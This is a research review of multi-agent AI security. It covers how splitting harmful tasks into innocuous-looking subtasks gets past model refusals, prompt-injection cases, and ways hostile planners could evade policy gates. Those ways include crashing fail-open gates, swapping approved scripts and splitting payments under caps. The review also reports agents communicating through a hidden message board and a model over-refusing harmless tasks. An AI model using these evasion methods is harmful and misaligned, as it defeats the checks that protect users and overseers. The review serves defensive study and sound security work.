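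Most of the increase came from the system refusing fewer tasks. Working alone, Claude refused about a quarter of the tasks in all three runs, while the system with GPT-5 as orchestrator refused fewer than 2% in all three.

To find out why, Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Claude had consistently refused alone but that the multi-agent system had never refused. They gave each task to Claude alone in three forms:

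| What Claude received | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The user's original request | 27.9% |
| All the orchestrator's subtasks, joined into one list | 79.1% |
| A request that Claude reconstructed from the subtasks and the first screenshot | 86.1% |

The first figure is above zero because Claude's refusals vary from run to run. The researchers chose these tasks for their contrast, so the gap would probably be smaller on tasks in general.

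The second row is the most informative because Claude could see every step and still went ahead. Ding and colleagues conclude that splitting a task hides the user's intent, which would otherwise have alerted the model to the danger. The phishing example fits this explanation. A user who says that an account is frozen and that an email explains how to fix it is describing a familiar scam, but a list of things to click and type leaves that story out. The model may also be more willing to follow a detailed list because somebody seems to have already decided to do the task. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

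Nearly all the refusals in CoAct-1 came from the orchestrator, before it delegated anything. The researchers then varied the size of the subtasks, using 80 tasks that had caused harm in at least one earlier run. When each subtask allowed the operator only two actions, the orchestrator refused 5 of the 80 tasks. When it had to hand over the whole task as one subtask, it refused 15. It also sometimes replaced a dangerous instruction with a safe one, such as reporting a phishing email. The operator refused one task when the subtasks were smallest and two when they were largest.

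Larger subtasks therefore helped the orchestrator but made almost no difference to the operator. This is discouraging for blind planners, because CoAct-1's orchestrator could see the screen. A blind planner would receive only the user's harmless request and have little reason to refuse it. Only the operator could then notice the threat, and in CoAct-1 the operator almost never refused.

### When the request itself is harmful

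In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied malicious users instead. They tested 13 arrangements of agents on harmful browser, desktop and coding tasks, and recorded whether the planner or an executor refused. In the arrangements with a central planner, each executor started with a fresh prompt containing only the planner's instruction.

One task was to write an email impersonating a vendor to obtain confidential project details. GPT-4o (2024) refused when it worked alone, but it did not refuse in any role when it served as the planner and as four specialists, each limited to one type of action. The planner gave the form-filling specialist the recipient, subject and message one at a time, then had the clicking specialist press "Send".

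The table shows GPT-4o's results for two arrangements. The single-executor arrangement is closer to a single-shot plan, because the planner hands over a list of steps and receives no reports while the executor works through it.

| Environment | Executors | Planner refused | Executors refused, out of the tasks passed on | Harmful tasks completed | Completed by GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
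| Browser | One | 90.0% | 3 of 10 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Browser | Four specialists | 45.0% | 2 of 55 | 31.0% | 10.0% |
| Code writing | One | 47.5% | 22 of 84 | 23.1% | 9.4% |
| Code writing | Four specialists | 25.6% | 51 of 119 | 17.5% | 9.4% |
| Desktop | One | 72.7% | 7 of 12 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Desktop | Four specialists | 63.6% | 9 of 16 | 9.1% | 4.5% |

The fourth column matters most here, because a hostile planner would pass everything on. The browser specialists stopped almost nothing that reached them, while the coding specialists stopped more than 40%. This is probably because a specialist asked to write malicious code has to produce the harmful output itself, unlike one asked to fill in a subject line. In a summary of the work, Hagag and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why the effects differ so much between environments.

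GPT-5.4 (2026) did far better, mostly because it refused harmful tasks as the planner. It completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement with a central planner and separate executors, and none of the coding tasks. It passed at most two of the 160 coding tasks to its executors, too few to show what they would have caught.

In the browser arrangement with one executor, GPT-5.4 passed 39 of 100 tasks to the executor. The executor refused 11 of them and completed 3. In the other 25, it took at least one harmful action but didn't finish the task.

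### Planners that provide no protection

SafeAgents, a test framework from Microsoft Research, also separates planners' refusals from executors' refusals. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare a single agent with several multi-agent systems, including Magentic, whose orchestrator delegates one small action at a time. All the agents in the table ran on GPT-4o.

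| Benchmark | Harmful tasks completed by a single agent | Completed by Magentic | Stopped by Magentic's executors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode (harmful code) | 62.5% | 83.7% | 9.0% |
| Agent Security Bench (instructions added to the prompt) | 81.5% | 92.5% | 3.0% |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 57.3% | 29.0% | 52.0% |
| SafeArena (harmful tasks on websites) | 46.0% | 33.6% | 30.5% |

Arora and colleagues argue that instructions such as "click button" hide the goal from executors, and cite Magentic's results on SafeArena as evidence. This is plausible, but Magentic completed fewer harmful tasks on SafeArena than the single agent did. LangGraph, which gives executors larger subtasks, completed only 16.8% of the harmful tasks. However, its planner stopped about half of all tasks, so its executors do not account for most of that low completion rate.

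Some of the executors' refusals on AgentHarm also followed a failure by the planner. When Magentic's planner does not produce a plan, the system has no rule for stopping, so it passes the task to the executors, which usually refuse.

A test with a smaller model, Qwen3-30B (2025), is more relevant to untrustworthy planners because Magentic's planner never stopped a task when it ran on this model. The executors stopped 81.9% of the AgentHarm tasks but only 0.7% of the RedCode tasks. Both benchmarks contain openly harmful requests, so executors that refuse most harmful tasks of one type may still carry out those of another. The planner in this test also had no reason to disguise its requests, unlike a hostile planner.

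A refusal also has to be binding. In one LangGraph run, an executor refused a task, and the orchestrator gave it to another executor, which completed it. This was uncommon in the tests, but a hostile planner would have a strong incentive to reassign refused tasks. A planner limited to a single-shot plan could not respond to a refusal, but it could name a fallback executor in advance. Ending the request after any refusal would prevent both kinds of retry.

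### Subtasks written to look harmless

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) comes closest to testing a hostile planner. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks, such as altering invoices and falsifying audit logs. GPT-4o split each task into about six subtasks, with instructions to avoid any that would look harmful in isolation. An agent then carried out the subtasks in order, with its conversation history cleared between them, so only its changes to files and databases carried over.

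Six of the seven agents tested, including ones running on GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 (both 2026), refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the harmful tasks when they received them whole. After the tasks were split into subtasks, these agents refused at least one subtask in only 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks. The share of harmful tasks they completed rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused less than a quarter of the tasks it received whole.

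After the split, the agents failed mostly because they made mistakes in using the software. Refusals made up between 2.8% and 32.1% of failures, depending on which of the seven agents was tested. More capable agents may therefore complete more of these attacks, although GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the larger models' lower completion rates to overthinking.

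These results change how to interpret GPT-5.4's strong performance in the tests by Hagag and colleagues. In those tests, GPT-5.4 was both planner and executor, and as planner it refused most of the harmful requests. In DecompBench, a separate model split the requests and tried to get the subtasks accepted. Safety training that works on complete requests gave much less protection against the individual subtasks.

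GPT-4o also wrote all the subtasks before the agent carried out any of them, much as a single-shot planner would. It had a description of the environment but received no feedback during the run. Even so, this 2024 model could write harmful plans that agents from 2026 often completed. Attackers have used similar methods in practice. Kothamasu and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers divided a cyberattack into subtasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

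### Violations that depend on the combination

Even an executor better at spotting disguised subtasks would have trouble when each step is acceptable and only the combination breaks a rule. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to let a company's board view live customer account data on personal devices. The plan extracts the records, reformats them and publishes them to an outside service. Each step is routine, but together they send personal data outside the company, which its policy forbids without a data protection agreement.

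A language model, rather than the researchers, wrote the 14 attack requests for the main test, all of which sounded like ordinary business requests. An orchestrator running on a small open-weight OpenAI model (2025) turned each into three steps. Ten of the plans counted as violations even though two safety filters had passed every step.

This is limited evidence about executors because the pipeline was simulated and the test measured filters rather than refusals by models carrying out the steps. Ahad and colleagues report in their abstract that every step passed six families of classifier, but only two of the six determined that result. WildGuard, one of the other four, flagged 16 of the 42 steps, though it also flagged 7 of 24 steps from harmless plans.

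The paper also offers a proof that no filter checking one step at a time can close the gap, but the proof assumes that each step is safe by itself, which is the point in question. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to look for problems in individual steps, it found at least one in each of the 14 plans. A capable executor might therefore object to some steps that simple filters allow. It would still need to know the company's policy and where the data came from, and the step's text may include neither.

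### The cost of telling executors more

Designers could give executors more context, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In the 43-task test by Ding and colleagues, Claude caused much less harm when given the user's original request than when given the orchestrator's subtasks. But Hagag and colleagues found that giving every GPT-4o agent the full history of actions and reasoning reduced completed harm in only one of six combinations of environment and communication pattern. The browser specialists still refused only 2 of the 54 tasks that reached them. The user's own words may be more useful to an executor than a record of what other agents have done.

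Extra context also gives an executor more to leak than, say, just an account number and an amount. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou et al., 2026) studied agents that use memories of earlier tasks to help with new ones. In tests with two 2026 models, gpt-6.1-sol and Qwen3.8-27B, one malicious agent extracted up to 94% of the relevant earlier tasks from other agents' memories. These systems had no central planner, but a compromised planner could ask its executors for the same information.

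More context also gives an attacker more opportunities to persuade the executor. If the planner supplies the context, a compromised planner can tell the payment executor that the user has already approved a $9,000 transfer. Ordinary software could avoid this by copying the user's request to the executor without letting the planner edit it. The executor could then notice that the user asked to pay a $400 invoice.

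The executor cannot check a payment against the user's request if the user wrote only "pay the invoice that arrived by email today", because the request does not contain the amount or the account number. The executor would have to read the email, and dividing the agent was supposed to keep a model with a payment tool from reading text written by a stranger.

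## What checks between planner and executors stop a harmful plan?

Several designs from 2026 put a policy gate between the planner and its tools, on the assumption that the planner may be compromised and could propose anything. The gate is an ordinary program, such as one that compares a payment with the company's records, so a persuasive email has no effect on it.

### From a proposal to a payment

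Suppose a planner proposes a payment for today's invoice. The designs differ in detail, but a gate typically works like this:

1. The planner outputs a call to `send_money` with a payee and an amount. The call goes to the gate, so no money moves yet.
2. Software outside the model puts the call into a standard form, with a named operation and typed arguments. It replaces nicknames and shortcuts with the full account number or file path, so the rules apply to whatever the executor will really use.
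3. The gate collects facts that the planner cannot edit, such as who the user is, which vendors the company has approved and where each argument came from.
4. The gate checks the call against its rules. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a rule that denies a call overrides any rule that allows it, and a default applies if no rule matches.
5. If the call passes, the gate releases it to the executor. If not, the tool never runs.

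Like OpenSSH's monitor, the gate relies on its own records instead of the sender's word.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, proves that the gate accepts only actions its policy permits, whatever the planner writes. The planner cannot make the policy permit more actions, because changing the policy requires a signature the planner does not have.

The proof is just a few lines long because the gate, by definition, accepts only what the policy permits. Choosing what to permit is the hard part. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proves a similar result but does not claim that the policy is complete.

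Ordinary code is also better than a language model at applying exact limits. *VerAct* reports that having models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%, mostly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors. With a separate symbolic checker, agents running on four models broke no constraints in 28,080 episodes and succeeded in 80.1% of them. The constraints included medication limits and financial thresholds, which a program can check exactly, unlike whether an invoice is genuine.

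### Closing the planner's other routes to the tools

A gate can stop a harmful plan only if the planner cannot bypass it. *Parallax*, a design from April 2026, runs the planner in its own operating-system process, which cannot access files or run commands. It can connect only to the model's provider and to a second process, which contains the gate and the tools. The design separates planning from action but not from perception, because the planner still receives the results of its calls.

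The gate has four stages. Fixed rules settle the clear cases, such as attempts to read files containing passwords or login keys. A set of attack patterns and a small trained classifier check most other actions. Some ambiguous actions go to a separate language model, which receives only the proposed action, and the hardest go to a person. If the person does not answer within five minutes, the gate blocks the action.

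An error at any stage also blocks the action. By contrast, the gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) lets a call through if its own code fails, to avoid blocking legitimate work. That may be sensible for catching an honest agent's mistakes, but a hostile planner could look for inputs that crash the gate.

To test Parallax, its developer bypassed the planner and sent harmful tool calls directly to the gate. In preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B had refused to propose any of the harmful actions, so those runs could not show whether the gate worked.

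With its default settings, the gate blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. The three attacks it missed were the deletion of a temporary file, a web request to a plausible address, and a command that lists a computer's environment variables, which can include passwords. With its strictest settings, it blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions.

These figures are probably optimistic. Early tests exposed gaps in the rules, such as password files they didn't cover, and the developer closed these gaps and added 17 attack patterns before recording the final results. New attacks would be a fairer test. The gate also does not analyse what a script does, so a hostile planner could save a harmful script and then run it, and the gate would detect only a file write and an ordinary command.

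Each time the planner's process starts, it tries several things it should be unable to do, such as reading a known file, and the system shuts down if any of them works. Isolation needs this kind of testing because it can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in settings meant to be independent communicated through a hidden message board, as Anderson describes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

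### Tracing where an argument came from

Some harmful actions look harmless until the gate knows their history. Sending an email is fine if the contents are public, but not if an attacker's document prompted the agent to include a secret. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (February 2026), therefore records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Its rules are in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases:

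```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The gate denies action `a` if it sends something outside and depends on both untrusted and secret content. The "untrusted" and "secret" labels spread through the graph, so an agent cannot remove them by summarising a document first.

FORGE's guarantee depends on its trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. These are the code that intercepts actions, the code that builds the graph and the monitor that applies the rules, but not the planner. The guarantee also requires every relevant action to pass through the monitor. Agent code that opens its own low-level network connection, for example, would bypass the monitor.

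The researchers tested FORGE on AgentDojo with GPT-4o (2024), running the ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times for each defence. For the results below, the software also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool outputs.

| Additional defence | Attack success rate | Utility without an attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Allow only tools that a model selects from the user's request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
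| FORGE, restricting actions once untrusted content is in the context | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, checking where each argument came from | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

For one attack, AgentDojo counts an attempt as a success even if the gate blocks it. Without those cases, the attack success rates for the two FORGE policies fall to 0.3% and 0.2%. Checking individual arguments was therefore about as secure as the broader restriction and preserved nearly twice the utility, though utility was still 21 percentage points lower than with the repeated request alone. The remaining attacks succeeded through the agent's final reply, which FORGE does not check, for instance by getting the agent to recommend the attacker's hotel.

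The argument policy accepts a destination only if it appears in the user's request, the operator's records or another trusted source. This could also help against a hostile planner, because an account number the planner invented would normally appear in none of these sources. However, the published rule for destinations applies only after untrusted content influences the action. An operator who distrusts the planner would have to remove that condition.

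Gates can increase utility. On a customer-service benchmark with three models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. When an agent tried to break a business rule, it received an explanation and could correct itself. A planner that can plan only once would not get that benefit.

### Keeping an approval attached to the action

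An approved action can still change before it reaches an outside system such as a bank. Zheng and Yang therefore distinguish three events in CONTINUITY, their design from September 2026. A proposal is the action the planner requests, admission is the decision to authorise it, and an effect is a change in the outside world. Zheng and Yang assume that a compromised planner will make harmful proposals, so their tests count harmful effects rather than harmful proposals.

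Each component signs a record of what it received and what it passed on. Any change to a protected detail needs the kind of signed evidence already described for account numbers. The last component before the tool requires a single-use permit for that exact action. Immediately before acting, it checks again that nobody has withdrawn the permission.

The system can also use a value from an untrusted source, such as the amount on an invoice, if a trusted validator signs a release for it. The release lets that value fill the amount field for that task only, and it can set a range, such as 1 to 20,000 cents. If an outside value has no release, the system stops and asks for further approval.

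Besides the attacks already described, Zheng and Yang ran 700 ordinary tasks, all of which the system completed, and 200 tasks with an unreleased outside value, all of which it escalated. A list of permitted tools, used alone, stopped none of the attacks. Leaving one route to a tool unguarded allowed harmful effects in 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting. Removing the checks on where individual values came from also allowed harmful effects in 24. The complete process took a median of 7.17 milliseconds, excluding network and model time.

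The effects were simulated, and the trusted computing base is large. It includes the people or systems that grant permissions, the validators that sign releases, the directory of account numbers, the cryptographic keys and the components that run the final check. If the directory lists the attacker's account under a vendor's name, the system will treat that account as the vendor's.

### Dividing the work among four roles

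Accountants have long used separation of duties, which means that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive operation. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this rule to agents that run commands on a computer. A planner drafts actions, and a gate allows them, denies them or asks a person. An executor rechecks each approval before acting. An auditor regularly reviews the log afterwards, so it can discover harm but not prevent it.

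Jing first tested whether a model could replace the gate if given instructions alone. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged 150 cases five times, with instructions to require approval for anything dangerous. Overall, they permitted 78.1% of openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of attempts to disguise one.

Those rates are hard to interpret because Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming the agent might approve its own request. If a careful person answered those requests, far fewer of the operations might go ahead. The inconsistency between runs is more informative. Even at temperature 0, which should make a model's answers most repeatable, the five answers to a case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. A hostile planner could exploit this by resubmitting a refused action.

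The main benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 normal tasks and 122 disguised attacks. The table covers the 117 disguised attacks that could run, and again counts a request for approval as permission. The last setup adds a sandbox enforced by the operating system.

| Setup | Disguised attacks permitted | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
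| The full design without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| The full design with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox accounts for all of the last improvement. A path to a protected folder can take many forms, and the gate missed some of them. The sandbox restricts where a program can write, regardless of how the command looks. It also caused all the refusals of normal tasks, mostly because it allowed writing in fewer places than the gate did.

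The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing then ran 94 of the attacks in the real sandbox, and five of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect (7.6%). The close match is a coincidence, because the simulation had predicted that five entirely different attacks would take effect. The simulation treated a block on writing to a file as a block on deleting it too, but one real attack deleted a file on another drive.

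A direct comparison gives stronger evidence that the sandbox works. Jing ran 88 of the commands both with and without it. The sandbox stopped 45 that ran without it, and no command ran only with the sandbox.

The tests also found four programming faults that nobody had noticed when reviewing the design:

- An approval covered the description of an action but not the file it would run. A planner could get a harmless script approved, replace its contents and run it.
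- A planner could use the same approval more than once.
- When eight processes wrote to the log at once, it lost 31.3% of the records, which would leave the auditor with an incomplete history.
- A coding error made the gate refuse two kinds of valid request, which looked like strictness.

Checking the exact bytes of a file before running it raised the share of attacks on approvals that were blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. A script can be swapped, which is a good reason for a gate to approve exactly what will run rather than a planner's description of it.

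### Reviewing the whole plan

Like executors, gates that check one call at a time can miss harmful combinations. Suppose the rules cap each payment at $5,000, and a hostile planner tries to send $9,000 to a colluding vendor. It can split the sum into two payments of $4,500, each of which satisfies the cap. *AuthGuard-R* extends its result to whole plans by treating a plan as authorised if every action in it passes, so its proof would not rule out this plan.

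A single-shot plan lets a checker read every step and branch before any tool runs, as ACE's software does to track private data. For example, the checker can add up two payments in the plan before either is sent. A gate that records earlier calls could also block the second payment, but the first would already have gone through. Rejecting the plan in advance avoids leaving the task half done. A person could also approve one plan, if they can follow it, instead of answering a series of requests.

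A reviewer cannot check values that are unknown before the run, such as the account number in the invoice program, so software has to check them during the run.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe rules that combine the two. If the user asks to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy can require the agent to list the transactions first, then allow a payment only to a sender in that list and only for the amount that person sent. FORGE handles some similar cases. If the user asks to delete the largest file, its policy identifies that file from the listing and blocks the agent from deleting any other.

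To measure worst-case security, Tiffany and colleagues checked whether each policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. The agents' success rates stayed within a few percentage points of those without a policy. This method suits hostile planners because the result does not depend on how skilfully a particular planner attacks. The lower figures for Toolathlon suggest that longer tasks leave more room for harm that the policy allows.

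In one of FORGE's tests, a user asked for the highest-rated hotel below a price limit for certain dates. Planted text told the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the same dates. The policy allowed this booking because the hotel was in the trusted catalogue, the dates matched the request, and no rule covered price. The agent booked the hotel in three runs without the repeated user request. A price rule would have stopped the booking, but someone would have had to anticipate the need for it.

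### Who writes the policy?

Administrators can write the rules by hand if an agent has a narrow job. Jing's gate has only 17 rules. A fixed policy for a general assistant would have to permit every action that any task might need.

Sapien therefore has a separate model write a new policy for each request. *Trident* does the same, and its policy model receives only the user's request, a standing policy and the tool definitions. The policy model then becomes part of the trusted computing base. Tiffany and colleagues assume that an attacker may have altered the planner's weights but that the policy model is sound. However, a policy model could share the planner's backdoor, as could a critic built on the planner's model. If it did, a handwritten limit on payments would still apply.

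A trustworthy model can also misunderstand what people want. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a model translated an airline's written policy into Datalog five times, and each version went through 15 trials on new tasks. Two versions succeeded in every trial, as did a handwritten policy. The other three succeeded in 10, 13 and 14 trials.

Seven of the eight failures were legitimate cancellations that the translated rules blocked. Some versions, for example, required a reason for every cancellation, although the airline required one only when the claim relied on travel insurance. All five versions had agreed with a judge model on every decision recorded during development. The judge was the same model as the translator, so both could misinterpret a rule in the same way.

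These mistakes were found because they stopped customers from getting what they were entitled to. A missing prohibition is harder to find because it has no effect until an agent tries an action that should have been forbidden. Tests with well-behaved agents may never reveal the gap, but an attacker who has compromised the planner would have a reason to look for it.

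## How many tasks does an agent fail because its planner cannot see?

Keeping the planner blind can make an agent fail tasks even when nobody is attacking it. Grounding means fitting a plan to the actual state of the world. An ordinary agent grounds its plan by looking at the result of each step before choosing the next, but a blind planner has to anticipate those results. It can lack three kinds of information.

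The planner may lack information about the starting state. In an example from Foerster and colleagues, the user asks the agent to "increase font here", and the planner has to guess what program is open and what "here" means. The planner may also lack information about the format of a tool's results, so it cannot write code that picks out the right part. Or the steps themselves may be in data the planner cannot see, as when the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email.

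Developers can document formats in advance, and a planner can prepare branches for several starting states, but neither measure helps much when the steps of the task are written in data the planner cannot see.

### Tools that return unfamiliar data

In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the user asks which sensors on a chiller could reveal an overheating compressor. The tool that lists sensors returns the number of sensors and the path to a file of their names. An ordinary agent would see the path and open the file, but Claude Fable 5 had to plan without seeing the tool's output, so it had to write the line that opens the file before calling the tool.

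It could do this because the researchers had added every tool's output format to its description. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest, one-time job and point out that CaMeL's developers had to do it too. Their view is reasonable for a fixed set of tools, but probably less so if outside companies keep adding and changing them.

Even with the formats documented, blind planners completed fewer tasks. The table shows utility without attacks on two benchmarks. In AssetOpsBench, an orchestrator divides industrial maintenance tasks among four specialists. MultiAgentDojo adapts AgentDojo for teams of agents. All agents in a team used the same model.

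| Model | AssetOpsBench: ordinary agents | Separate CaMeL agents | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: ordinary agents | Separate CaMeL agents | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
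| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (2025) | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

"Separate" means that each agent has a blind planner but can put anything in its messages to other agents. Planted instructions can therefore reach another agent's planner, as the researchers demonstrated with GPT-5.2. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent's planner treated the request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan.

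Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' design for teams of agents, closes this gap by passing the summary as a variable that the next planner cannot read. Across 949 attacks on each of the five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% for ordinary agents, 0.2% for separate CaMeL agents and zero for multi-CaMeL.

Peters-Gill and colleagues say multi-CaMeL loses only modestly more utility than separate agents. On MultiAgentDojo this is true of Fable 5, but the additional loss was 7 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 13 for GPT-4.1 and 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers have better evidence for their other conclusion, that stronger models lose less to blind planning overall. Fable 5 scored low on MultiAgentDojo partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 as an ordinary team and 84.4% with either form of CaMeL.

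Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, so on this benchmark multi-CaMeL lowered its utility by 21 points without measurably improving security. But the benchmark used stock attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that adaptive attackers have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition.

Most failures with CaMeL happened because it committed to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes the need for another action became clear only from a tool's output, and the program had no branch for it.

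Some of the successes are also doubtful. One task is to read two people's websites and send them feedback. The planner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the feedback into its program before the agent had opened either site. Dora's feedback was that her site had a "clean design" and informative content, although the site's genuine text was one sentence and an email address. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the task as completed.

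### Plans for a screen the planner cannot see

The starting state matters more when an agent operates a computer by clicking and typing. Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL-NOVA, their version of CaMeL for such agents, on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. NOVA stands for Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action, which is the order its plans follow:

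1. The plan has a perception model describe the screen.
2. A second model call compares that description with a guess the planner wrote in advance, such as "We are viewing a website", and answers OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The interpreter uses the answer to choose a branch.
3. The plan has a perception model locate the right button or field, and the interpreter clicks or types. The software then checks whether the screen changed.

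GPT-5's plan for the task "browse the natural products database" begins by checking whether the screen shows a website, the desktop or an empty browser tab. If a website is open, the plan is to look for the site's own search box, trying two descriptions of it and two ways of finding it. If the desktop is showing, the plan is to look for a browser icon and, if there isn't one, to open the browser from the system's launcher.

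The task starts on drugs.com, where the natural products database is several clicks away under a list of drug categories. Planners tended to leave the site and search the web for other such databases they knew from training. Foerster and colleagues had to add strong general advice to the prompt about exploring an open website before leaving it.

Such plans stay manageable because many branches can rejoin. Three yes-or-no facts about the screen give eight possible starting states, but the plan needs only three checks if each one leaves the computer in a known state, for example by opening the browser if it is closed. The plans are still much longer than those for AgentDojo, whose tools have fixed names and return structured data.

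| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL on OSWorld, basic prompt | CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Share of branches that depend only on values inside the plan | 79.4% | 7.0% | 9.4% |

The last row shows why OSWorld is harder to plan for. Most branches in the AgentDojo plans depend on things like loop counters, which the planner controls. In the OSWorld plans, over 90% of branches depend on what the agent observes or on whether an action worked.

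On 60 tasks that the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B had solved as an ordinary agent, the version with a basic prompt solved 18.3% within three attempts, while CaMeL-NOVA, with its longer plans, solved 58.3%. On the first attempt, they solved 6.7% and 41.7%. The basic version succeeded only on short tasks, such as changing a font size.

Fallbacks may help so much because failures compound across steps. If a task takes ten steps and each works 90% of the time, the plan works about 35% of the time. If each step has an independent, equally reliable fallback, the step works 99% of the time and the plan about 90%. Real failures are not independent, so the actual benefit is smaller.

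### What the headline figures mean

Foerster and colleagues introduced CaMeL-NOVA in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They report in the abstract that the system retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models and improves smaller open-source models by up to 19%. Both figures depend on giving CaMeL-NOVA more attempts than the ordinary agent had.

The 57% comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) had solved as an ordinary agent. CaMeL-NOVA, with Claude as its perception model, solved 31 of these (28.4%) on the first attempt and 62 (56.9%) within five attempts.

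The ordinary agent was also limited to 15 steps. It scored 37.7% on the whole benchmark, compared with a published 58.1% for the same model with 50 steps. CaMeL-NOVA therefore retained 57% of the performance of a step-limited agent.

The comparison also puts CaMeL-NOVA at a disadvantage in other ways. The 109 tasks are those that Claude solved in a single run, and it would probably fail some of them in a second run. The researchers also did not test this version of CaMeL-NOVA on the tasks that Claude had failed, and CaMeL-NOVA might have solved some of those.

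The 19% improvement is relative. UI-TARS alone scored 24.4% in one attempt, and CaMeL-NOVA with UI-TARS as its perception model scored 29.0% in three attempts. Both scores include 30 tasks that OSWorld's scripts cannot check and that it counts as solved by default. The next table separates these effects.

| | Solved, of the 339 checkable tasks | Score with the 30 default successes |
|---|---|---|
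| UI-TARS alone, one attempt | 60 (17.7%) | 24.4% |
| CaMeL-NOVA, one attempt | 51 (15.0%) | 22.0% |
| CaMeL-NOVA, three attempts | 77 (22.7%) | 29.0% |

With one attempt each, CaMeL-NOVA did slightly worse than UI-TARS alone. CaMeL-NOVA also added a much larger model to do the planning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the planner's blindness. A good planner can make up for a weak agent's poor reasoning and still fail some tasks because it cannot see. Measuring the effect of blindness would require running the same planner on the same tasks with and without sight of the screen.

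With Claude as the perception model, the share of tasks solved at least once kept rising with more attempts and reached about 73% after 20, so many of the failures came from bad guesses in a particular plan. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that this measure, pass@k, is an upper bound. OSWorld has scripts that can pick out a successful attempt, but a user's own computer usually doesn't.

### The planner's quality and the cost

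The choice of perception model made little difference. On the 60 UI-TARS tasks, CaMeL-NOVA solved 65.0% within five attempts with UI-TARS, 66.7% with OpenCUA-32B and 68.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The choice of planner mattered more. The researchers tried nine planners on 17 tasks, with up to five attempts each. GPT-5 solved 12 tasks, Grok-4 solved 10, and the other seven solved four to six each. Weaker planners left out fallbacks or had no good strategy for navigating a complicated program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Gemini models also wrote nearly the same plan each time, so further attempts rarely helped.

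The test is small, and GPT-5's lead came from its later attempts. On the first attempt, GPT-5 solved three tasks, while Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved five. GPT-5.1, a later version, solved only six in total. The ranking may therefore depend on how well the long prompt suited each model, as well as on planning ability.

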